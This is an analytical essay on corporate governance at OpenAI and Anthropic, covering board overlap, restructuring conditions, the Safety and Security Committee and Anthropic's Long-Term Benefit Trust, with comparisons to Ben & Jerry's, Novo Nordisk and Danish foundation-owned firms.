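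If Altman did largely shape the board, the immediate danger is that it will do too little. Fried seems to agree, telling Gioino that the directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy" in the near term. He worries instead about their successors, whom nobody can predict, and bases this worry mainly on what happened at an ice-cream company.

### Ben & Jerry's and its parent companies

When Unilever, a consumer-goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the Ben & Jerry's board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. Independent directors held nine of the eleven seats. They elected their own successors, and only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

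These directors therefore owed nothing to the chief executive, and they were willing to oppose him. According to the board, its objections in 2008 stopped the closure of a factory in Vermont. Such disputes stayed private for two decades.

In July 2021 the board decided to end sales in the West Bank by not renewing its Israeli licensee's contract. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive promised in the public announcement that the company would stay in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, though it had also just published disappointing results. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued, settled, and sued again in 2024.

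Through all of this, Unilever left the independent directors in their seats. Their appointment rights failed only after Unilever split off its ice-cream brands in late 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years of service. The limit counted years already served, so it immediately disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than do so, leaving only the two directors the parent had appointed. Magnum reportedly planned to name a new independent chair, who would choose the others. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

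Magnum changed the rules about who could serve, so it didn't need to win a vote among the independent directors. Directors' right to choose their successors is therefore weak if someone else can change the eligibility rules, unless a court will intervene quickly.

Fried and Reiter conclude instead that the directors hurt Unilever and made permanent the sales they had wanted to stop. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that the structure was at fault because it exposed a company with a social purpose to an unchecked parent. The facts fit both accounts. The directors could start a fight but couldn't win it, because the chief executive and all the staff answered to Unilever. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in 2023, when they had the votes to act but lacked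 the staff's support.

The OpenAI Foundation is safer from this kind of attack because it has no parent company to rewrite its bylaws. Investors in OpenAI Group have only a limited right to remove its directors. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation can replace them at once. If votes matched shareholdings when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 36 per cent of those votes (27 ÷ 74), enough to block any removal by itself.

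A hostile successor at the Foundation would more likely come from inside the board. Six new directors with different priorities would be a majority of the eleven-member board, and they could then choose all later directors without changing any rules.

### Other ways to fill the seats

A self-perpetuating board can resist investors for decades, as Ben & Jerry's did, but it can also drift. Fried and Reiter think nobody in 2000 would have expected Ben & Jerry's directors to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Drift towards the chief executive is harder to notice because it causes no public dispute. One simple safeguard would be to let only the outside directors nominate and elect new members. Altman could still suggest names, but the board could publish who had suggested each new director.

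Directors have more distance from the chief executive when a separate body chooses them. Anthropic's trustees elect most of its directors, and a charitable trust chooses the whole board of Hershey, the chocolate company. But the trustees at both choose their own successors, which raises the same questions about their independence. Hershey's trustees have an easier job than Anthropic's because their duty is to earn money for a school, and a profitable company helps them do that.

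Staff could elect some directors. Danish law lets employees elect one director for every two that shareholders elect, including at Novo Nordisk, a drug company controlled by a foundation. Staff directors would know far more about OpenAI's work than most outsiders. They would probably have voted to keep Altman in 2023, given how many of their colleagues demanded his return. But they could have warned the other directors how the staff would react, which the four who dismissed him badly misjudged.

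A public official could also nominate one or two directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California already expect the Foundation to choose Group directors who will serve the mission. According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general could apparently intervene if it does not. A director nominated by an attorney general would owe Altman nothing, but attorneys general in both states are politicians, so their nominee might have political loyalties. One such seat would let a director observe the board's deliberations on the public's behalf without giving a public official control of the company.

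Fixed terms protect directors the chief executive wants to ease out, provided the terms are set in advance and the chief executive has no say in renewing them. But they can also make co-option worse. If outside directors may serve for no more than nine years, all of them will have joined under the current chief executive once he has held the job that long. At OpenAI, a nine-year limit would remove D'Angelo in 2027, leaving no outside director who joined before Altman became chief executive. Term limits would strengthen the board only if someone other than Altman had the main say in choosing D'Angelo's replacement.

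## When the same people sit on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it has mostly appointed its own members. The board can also remove the Group's directors, which in principle gives the charity final authority over the business. But most of the people voting on a removal would be Group directors themselves, voting on their own seats or those of fellow directors.

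| Where they sit, late 2026 | Directors |
|---|---|
| Both boards | Bret Taylor (chair of both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince |
| Foundation only | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano |
| Group only | Nobody |

Removing a Group director takes six votes at a full meeting of the Foundation's board. Kolter and Christiano have two, so at least four of the nine dual directors (those on both boards) must join them. If all nine vote to keep Altman, he stays, even if Kolter and Christiano vote to remove him.

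A second board is most useful when the first has made a mistake. Suppose the Group's directors would overlook a serious problem in 30 per cent of cases. If a second board were equally fallible but judged independently, both boards would miss the problem in only 9 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3). If the second board consists mostly of the same people, the figure stays close to 30 per cent.

### The terms of the restructuring

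The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, on nearly identical conditions. OpenAI accepted California's conditions in a memorandum with the state's attorney general, and the Delaware Department of Justice published a summary of Delaware's. People who also direct the business hold most of the powers that these conditions secured for the public's benefit.

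| Power (paragraph of the California memorandum) | Who exercises it | Overlap with the Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the Group's directors (2) | Foundation board | 9 of 11 |
| Approve major changes at the Group (7) | Foundation board | 9 of 11 |
| Require safeguards or halt a release (9–11) | Safety and Security Committee | The chair must not sit on the Group's board; other members may |
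| Judge which Group directors are independent (15) | Group board | Complete |
| Run the audit, pay and nominating committees (16) | Independent Group directors | Complete |
| Train dual directors in their duties (21) | The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers | The compliance officer works for the Group |

Paragraph 7 covers six kinds of change that need the Foundation's written approval. The Group may not, without it:

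- amend its governance guidelines
- change its stated mission
- sell the company or material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions
- alter its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock

These approval rights protect the Foundation well against outside investors. If OpenAI Group lists its shares, for example, new shareholders can't gain a vote in choosing directors unless the Foundation agrees. The rights protect much less against the Group's own directors, who could propose a change on the Group's board and then make up nine of the eleven Foundation directors approving it.

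The attorneys general provided some outside scrutiny. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the Group's mission or a material cut in the rights of its Class N stock. California can hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense, and any dispute would go to a San Francisco court. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must also be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. The attorney general gets no veto from these terms, but someone outside both boards would know about a major change in advance.

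The three committees in paragraph 16 may contain only independent directors, so Altman cannot sit on the one that oversees pay. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that the committees existed or of who was on them. The nominating committee can only recommend candidates, because the Foundation appoints the Group's directors. But since the two boards currently overlap, the committee's members would be recommending candidates to the Foundation board, which they also sit on.

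Annual training is the only condition that provides dual directors with guidance on handling their two sets of duties. One of the trainers, the Group's chief compliance officer, works for the company whose interests the directors are learning to set aside. The conditions also call for conflict-of-interest policies, which OpenAI has not published. The conditions do not expressly require a dual director to withdraw when the two organisations' interests diverge, nor do they expressly require the Foundation's board to have its own lawyers.

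### Who else can remove the Group's directors

Article V of the Group's charter, cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), gives investors a limited right to remove the Group's directors. On a board of nine, they could remove up to three directors in any twelve months, but only by a two-thirds vote.

Accounts of the two-thirds vote differ. Fried and Reiter describe it as two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation. Not For Private Gain says the Foundation's 26 per cent would make a removal harder, which implies that its shares count. If votes matched shareholdings when the restructuring closed, investors would need about 49 per cent of all shares on the first reading and 67 per cent on the second, which is nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation did not own.

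The right is therefore hard to use, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. But investors are most likely to organise against directors who have cost them money. Three safety-minded directors could lose their seats at once even if the whole Foundation board supported them.

### Safety decisions and everything else

Paragraph 8 requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues; they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A dual director therefore has the same duty on both boards on these issues. On other issues the duties differ, because the Group's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' returns, while the Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to the charity, its mission and the public.

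The rule's effect depends heavily on which decisions count as safety decisions. Releasing a model before its testers have finished clearly does. A large computing contract looks like ordinary finance, but if the company must release models quickly to pay for it, the contract could weaken safety more than any single release. It is also unclear whether lobbying counts, and Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the rule did not expressly cover it.

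A commentary in Fortune (2026), which urged the federal securities regulator to pause OpenAI's listing or put conditions on it, complained that the Group's charter leaves "safety and security decisions" undefined. The California memorandum partly defines them by including everything the members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. Arguably, the committee could therefore bring a subject under the mission-only rule just by taking it up. How widely it used this power might depend on who its members were. Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 15 per cent over three years, and a director who agrees will see safety issues in many more of the company's decisions than one who thinks the risk is negligible.

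The rule also concerns directors' reasons, which nobody else can observe. A director who is worried about revenue can nearly always find a safety argument for releasing a model, such as the danger of leaving the market to a less careful competitor, and may sincerely believe it. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time, of how the committee reached its important decisions. These records would make it harder to invent a reason afterwards, though they would not reveal motives.

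### The Safety and Security Committee

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then normally decides whether the model is safe enough to release. After that, the Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards or stop the release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.

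The memorandum calls for a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions. As the committee's chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, though he has no vote on the board. He must receive whatever the Group's directors regularly receive, and any other safety information they get.

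The committee's independence from the Foundation's other directors is less secure. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority in a decision on 15 September 2024, whose text OpenAI has not published. The board can presumably change that authority, since the memorandum requires it to notify the attorney general before any material change. If the committee halted a model that the Group badly wanted to release, dual directors would have enough votes on the Foundation's board to narrow the committee's powers, although they would have to explain the change to two attorneys general.

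Dual directors may also have a majority on the committee. In September 2024, OpenAI named Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the committee's members. If none of them has left, Christiano's arrival brings the total to five, three of whom also sit on the Group's board.

Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. He said, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He also testified that the committee's questions before a final review had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, usually a critic of OpenAI, called this encouraging and rated the company compliant with paragraph 11, which covers the power to halt a release.

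Kolter's evidence shows that the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it, but not what would happen in a serious dispute. The published testimony doesn't name the models or give the length of the delays, and some of the delays may have happened before the restructuring. The company also went along with the requests, but waiting two weeks for more test results costs fairly little. Altman might resist if the committee wanted to shelve a model that investors were counting on, because that could cost billions of dollars.

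Taylor gave a different impression at the same trial when he called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described safety as the Group's job. He was answering a lawyer who had asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and a foundation can oversee a company's safety work without doing research. But the case for the Foundation's control depends on the Group not being the only judge of its own safety. In October 2025, Taylor had said the Foundation's control keeps the mission "at the center".

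### Whether Christiano fills the second seat

OpenAI had to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. For most of that year, the overlap between the two boards grew instead. The OpenAI Foundation announced in July that Vélez and Vince were joining both boards, which left Kolter as the only one of the Foundation's ten directors without a seat on the Group's board. Christiano joined in September.

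The OpenAI Foundation's announcement makes clear that Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee, but is only a non-voting observer at the Group. Stokel-Walker described his position the same way in November. Some news reports wrongly put him on both boards.

Whether that meets the condition depends on which state's wording applies. Under the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the Group's board. Christiano and Kolter clearly meet that requirement. California's paragraph 14 instead requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

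If "current" refers to October 2025, when OpenAI signed the memorandum, Christiano does not count, and one of the directors then on both boards should have left the Group's board. OpenAI's description of its structure fits this reading, since it promised that a second Foundation director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board", which a newcomer could not do. If "current" refers to whoever is a director when the deadline arrives, Christiano counts.

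The attorneys general seem more likely to have intended the second reading. They worked on the conditions together, and Delaware's has no such restriction. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to meet the condition by appointing somebody new with relevant expertise, so even a critic did not think the seat had to go to an existing director. A newcomer also serves the purpose at least as well as someone who has just spent a year helping to run the business. Christiano therefore satisfies Delaware's condition and probably California's, though the Foundation's announcement mentions the commitments to the attorneys general without saying that he fulfils this one.

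The stricter reading would have affected the votes more. If a dual director had left the Group's board as well, the Foundation would now have three directors who don't sit on the Group's board, and they would need the votes of only three dual directors, rather than four, to remove a Group director.

Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. OpenAI has published no equivalent recusal rule for the nine people who sit on both of its boards.

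### The case for sharing directors

OpenAI says the boards overlap because it wants the mission and commercial success to "advance together" and aims "to avoid fragmented governance". This is a serious argument, because directors who sit on both boards hear about the business at the Group's meetings and can use what they learn at the Foundation's. A wholly separate board would depend more on management's reports, and the nonprofit's directors before 2023 often found such information inadequate.

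Separate boards can also give a company conflicting directions. Ben & Jerry's independent directors fought the company's owner for years over its social mission, with little benefit to either side. Two boards with the same members are unlikely to sue each other, and they can decide faster, which matters if a model has to be withdrawn quickly.

The information argument supports giving the nonprofit's directors access to the Group's meetings and documents much more than it supports giving them votes on the Group's board. Kolter and Christiano already attend the Group's meetings as observers. If observers can learn what they need there, the other nine could in principle do the same without voting.

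A better argument for shared directors is that a company whose two boards disagree about its basic direction will find it hard to raise money or keep staff. Parent companies often put their own people on a subsidiary's board for this reason. But that works most smoothly when the parent owns the whole subsidiary, because the two then have the same interests. At closing, other shareholders owned 74 per cent of OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit exists to benefit the public rather than those shareholders.

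### Nobody left to bargain for the charity

Under Delaware law, a director who sits on the boards of both a parent company and its subsidiary owes full loyalty to each. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, a conglomerate, owned just over half of the manufacturer UOP and bought out the remaining shareholders at $21 a share. Two men who sat on both boards had used UOP's information to conclude that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal. They gave their study to Signal but not to UOP's outside directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that there is no "safe harbor" for such divided loyalties. It suggested that the outcome might have been different if an independent committee of UOP's outside directors had bargained with Signal at arm's length.

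Similar conflicts can arise at OpenAI without anyone acting in bad faith. The company has reportedly proposed that leading AI developers each give the US government 5 per cent of their shares. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not made clear whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the Foundation would lose about $43 billion if all the shares came from its holding, or roughly $10 billion if the Group issued new shares and diluted everybody equally.

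The Foundation's directors should insist on new shares, while the Group's other investors would be better off if the Foundation paid. Except for Kolter and Christiano, all the directors in that negotiation would be on both sides, because nine of them sit on both boards.

Smaller cases are harder to notice. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a charity that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company money, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation may well have thought the project was a good use of charitable money. But if OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the gift saved the company's shareholders an expense. Most of the people who approved the gift for the Foundation are also directors of the Group.

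Sharing directors affects attitudes as well as transactions. Ellen Aprill, whose work on charities' subsidiaries predates the restructuring, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In 2025, Transformer described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. That description is harder to apply to the whole board now that Christiano has joined, and Kolter's committee had delayed models even before then. But Christiano and Kolter are among the few Foundation directors who have no seat on the Group's board.

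Not For Private Gain argues that if the dual directors come to put the Group first, the Foundation's powers would protect the Group's directors from its shareholders, because investors cannot choose anyone else. The directors would then answer mainly to one another rather than to the public or investors. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk.

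Removing the overlap would still leave a conflict of interest, because the Foundation's wealth depends on the Group's value. Its stake includes a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the Group would have to be worth more than $5 trillion, up from $500 billion at closing. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will lead the Safety and Security Committee to favour speed. A director who sat only on the Foundation's board would still have to decide how much the potential gain mattered to the charity, but would not also be responsible for the Group's sales.

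### Danish foundations and their companies

Most American charities don't own a large business, but Danish foundations have controlled some of their country's biggest companies for generations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Researchers can therefore compare foundations that are closely involved with their companies to those that are less involved.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann, a theorist of nonprofits, and the economist Steen Thomsen studied more than a hundred Danish companies in the years before the 2008 financial crisis took hold. They combined several features of each company's governance into a measure of how separate the foundation's board is from the management of the business, which they called managerial distance. Sharing directors reduces this distance. Companies with greater managerial distance performed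 better financially.

Their explanation is that a foundation's directors act more like owners when they keep some distance from the company. Directors who did not help make the company's plans can judge the results more objectively and change course without admitting a mistake of their own. Dual directors have to judge plans they helped make. If OpenAI Group's directors approved the release of a model that later caused harm, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would have to decide whether they themselves had been wrong.

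Poor performance could lead to shared directors rather than result from them, because a foundation may leave a thriving company alone and put its own directors on the board of a struggling one. The same could be true of outside directors at listed companies.

Hansmann and Thomsen also measured profit rather than charitable purpose. Profit is much easier to judge from a distance than the safety of an unreleased AI model. A distant Foundation board with poor information might judge OpenAI Group mainly by its revenue, just as hospital trustees seem to judge chief executives mainly by financial results. Hansmann and Thomsen's finding is a good reason to separate the people who run the company from the people who judge it, but only if those judging can still find out what the managers are doing.

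### A foundation that replaced its company's board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation did what the OpenAI Foundation could in principle do. It owns a little over a quarter of the drug company Novo Nordisk, a stake similar to the OpenAI Foundation's in the Group, but special shares give it about three-quarters of the votes. The share price of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak as competitors gained ground.

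In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer. The two boards then disagreed about how quickly to bring in new directors. The company's board wanted to add some new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much wider change. In October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave. Shareholders elected their replacements in November, in a vote the foundation could decide alone.

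The foundation got its way because a largely different group of people controlled its votes. Lund and his colleagues could argue with it, but they could not outvote it from within. If seven of OpenAI Group's directors disagreed with the other four members of the Foundation's eleven-person board, the seven would win.

The Novo Nordisk case is less useful for judging whether a foundation will act for its mission, because the foundation intervened over falling sales and share price. The foundation also ended up closer to the company, since Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, now chairs both. If the new strategy fails, he will have to judge, as the foundation's chair, a company board he leads. Taylor already has this problem at OpenAI.

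Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a more extreme version of this problem. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation. From 2020 to 2024, Mitchell Baker was both the foundation's chair and the corporation's chief executive, so she led the body that oversaw her own work. Baker left both boards in 2025, and each now has its own chair. OpenAI has never gone that far, because Altman does not chair either board, but it could copy the remedy by giving the Foundation a chair who does not sit on the Group's board.

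### How much separation would be enough

Two Foundation directors without a seat at the Group can ask awkward questions, record their dissent and settle a close vote. They cannot outvote the dual directors when those directors agree. That would take six directors without a Group seat, out of eleven. The Foundation could reach six without recruiting anyone to its own board if four of the nine dual directors gave up their votes at the Group and attended as observers, as Kolter and Christiano do. The Foundation could then fill the empty Group seats with people who sit only on the Group's board.

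The Foundation could also keep both boards' membership unchanged and give a committee of its Foundation-only directors its own lawyers and the final say on any deal between the two organisations. Until September 2026 that committee would have had one member. With Kolter and Christiano it could have two, the minimum under Delaware's rule on conflicted transactions when most of a board has a conflict. Two people could handle a dispute about shares or services, but they would be too few to decide whether to dismiss the Group's directors, because either could block the other.

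A chief executive who worked only for the Foundation would also help, because nobody now has the full-time job of representing its interests to the directors. The Foundation began looking for one in March 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. Not For Private Gain argued that Altman should be ineligible and that the job should go to someone who understands AI safety. An expert in grantmaking could run the grants well but still leave the Group's directors to supervise themselves.

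## A trust that elects most of the board

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of Anthropic's directors. None of the four trustees in office when the company listed its shares in November 2026 was also a director. The trustees do not run Anthropic, and they can dismiss its chief executive only through the directors they elect.

### What the trust is

Anthropic set up the trust as a purpose trust under Delaware law. The trustees of a purpose trust must pursue a stated aim, whereas most trusts benefit named people. This trust's aim matches the public benefit in Anthropic's charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

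The trust holds a single Class T share in Anthropic, which carries no right to profits. It is not a nonprofit company with its own board, and it has no endowment that grows with Anthropic's share price. Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable gifts. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) explains that this fund is separate from the trust.

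The trust has five seats, one of them vacant. The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). When Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The other three trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

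Accounts of the trustees' authority differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. loops presumes that this notice is meant to let the trust act through its directors. Trustees who disliked a plan would therefore have to persuade the directors or replace them.

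### Five classes of shares

The October prospectus and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the offering closed, describe the same five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
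| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which covers nearly everything that shareholders decide, including the election of three of the seven directors. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. The trust elects the other four directors through its Class T share, and the founders' votes do not count in that election.

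Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, but the Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent of the vote however much stock the founders give away or the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on the share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. It also lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

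### Who elected each director

The table below shows who elected each director before the listing and who controls each seat now.

| Director | Position | Elected before the listing by | Who now decides the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Common shareholders | The founders' share |
| Daniela Amodei | President, chair of the board | Common shareholders | The founders' share |
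| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | Holders of voting preferred stock | The founders' share |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, lead independent director | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant since May 2026 | Previously Jay Kreps | The trust | The trust |

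Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust. loops inferred from the make-up of the board that the trust had elected him.

There is no sign that the trust had filled Kreps's seat by 20 November, when the offering closed (Anthropic, 2026). So although the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, it apparently elected only three of the six directors in office.

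The listing also changed who controls Razavi's seat. Outside investors used to choose the director who filled it, but now the founders can choose anyone they like. Investors have therefore lost their only guaranteed representative on the board, and the founders alone now fill the three seats they used to share with investors.

### Dismissing the chief executive through the board

If the Class T directors wanted to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive and the other three directors disagreed, four Class T directors could outvote them by voting together. The three now in office could only tie, and the motion would fail even without the chief executive's casting vote.

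Three Class T directors could still succeed if both Amodeis recused themselves and left the meeting while Razavi stayed. Four directors would then be present, which is a quorum under Delaware's default rule, and three votes would be a majority. But Delaware's default rules do not require either sibling to leave, and Razavi could break the quorum by leaving too.

Amodei would keep his board seat after a dismissal, because the trust does not control that seat. The Class T directors would therefore have to stay united to choose his successor as well as to dismiss him. At the next election, he would need the founders' share to keep his seat. If all seven founders were still in the holding company, he and his sister would need two of the other five to vote with them. If the founders had no majority either way, the public shareholders' votes would decide.

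Unlike a founder with most of the votes at an ordinary company, the founders could not respond by voting out the Class T directors. If they acted early enough, they might instead be able to make the chief executive harder to dismiss. Delaware's default rules let shareholders amend a company's bylaws, which can require more than a simple majority of directors for a decision. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents it, the founders could use their 50.1 per cent to require five votes for a dismissal, one more than the trust's directors would have.

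### Replacing the directors first

If the Class T directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them. This would take four steps.

1. A majority of the trustees would have to agree. If they vote on directors as they do on new trustees, three of the present four would be enough.
2. The trust would use its Class T share to remove the reluctant directors and elect others.
3. One of the four seats needs additional approval, according to Zinner. This is apparently the staff vote that can follow an objection from the board's nominating committee.
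4. The new directors would have to conclude for themselves that the chief executive should go, and then win the vote on the board.

The third step could be the hardest. If the committee objected and employees sided with the chief executive, the trust might be left with only three directors and a tied board. It would be in a much stronger position if it had filled the empty seat before any dispute began, when appointing a capable outsider would be unlikely to alarm employees.

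A rough calculation shows how much the trustees' power to replace directors could matter. Suppose all four of the trust's seats are filled, the three other directors oppose a justified dismissal, and each Class T director supports it with probability 0.7. If the Class T directors decide independently, all four support it 24 per cent of the time. Now suppose that when they don't, each of the four trustees is willing to replace them with probability 0.7, and that the replacements always vote for dismissal. At least three trustees are willing 65 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of a dismissal rises to about 74 per cent.

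The second route also makes mistakes more likely. If each director and trustee has a 0.3 probability of supporting an unjustified dismissal, the trustees' power raises the chance of such a dismissal from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. The true effect is probably smaller in both cases, because the trustees chose these directors and may well trust their judgement.

The trustees' power to replace directors could also weaken after the founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Delaware's default rule lets shareholders remove directors on a staggered board like this only for cause. If Anthropic's charter does not exempt the Class T directors from that rule, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director they were unhappy with but had no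 cause to remove.

### Who chose the trustees

Critics can object that the trust was created by the people it is supposed to check. Anthropic's leaders designed it with outside lawyers, and the company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Those trustees and their successors chose all the later ones. The research on co-opted directors suggests that people who owe their seats to a chief executive watch him less closely, and the same could be true of trustees.

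Someone outside the trust had to choose the first five trustees, of whom only Shah remains. Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed Bernanke and Stubbs, but their appointments did not require her vote. Because terms last one year, each trustee depends on the other trustees, not on management, for renewal. A majority of the trustees could therefore remove a difficult colleague within a year by not renewing the term.

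Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But other trustees may wonder whether a good relationship with the chief executive could lead to a similar offer. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave the trust would greatly weaken that incentive.

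A ban on owning shares also does not cover ties through other organisations. Shah and Fontaine both run nonprofits, and the Public Benefit Fund will give money to nonprofits. A large grant to an organisation that a trustee leads could matter more to that trustee than a modest shareholding. The trust could bar grants to trustees' organisations, or at least disclose them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, raises a different concern, that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The first trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The current four know about global health, national security, economic crises and physics, but none has made a career in AI safety. They may still be good at choosing directors and resisting pressure, but they would probably find it harder to tell whether a technical reassurance from management was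 sound. The trust could fill its vacant fifth seat with someone able to make that judgment.

### Seats left empty

In 2023 Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority of directors within four years, with its share of the seats growing as certain dates passed and the company raised certain sums. By February 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. Narasimhan joined in April and Kreps left in May, so the trust could have had four directors in office for at most about seven weeks.

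Anthropic planned the gradual start because it wanted a chance to correct an experimental design and thought a young company works best with few people to consult. A careful search also takes time, particularly when the best candidates have commercial ties. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, and hurriedly replacing him with someone who had a similar conflict would have made little sense.

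This defence is weaker for the vacancy since May, because the founders' new voting power took shape while the seat was empty. In September the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under Delaware law, a change to a company's charter also needs the board's approval. The board then apparently had three Class T directors and three others. The Class T directors may have supported the plan, but the trust lacked the board majority it was meant to have while the company was deciding how much power its founders should have.

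The trustees control the pace of appointments, so they are partly responsible for the delay. They also had two vacancies of their own between August and October. It would help to require that any empty Class T seat be filled within, say, 90 days, with an interim director if the search took longer.

### Who can overrule the trust

Shareholders have always been able to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic said in 2023 that this would take "sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders" and that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, but it did not say how large they were.

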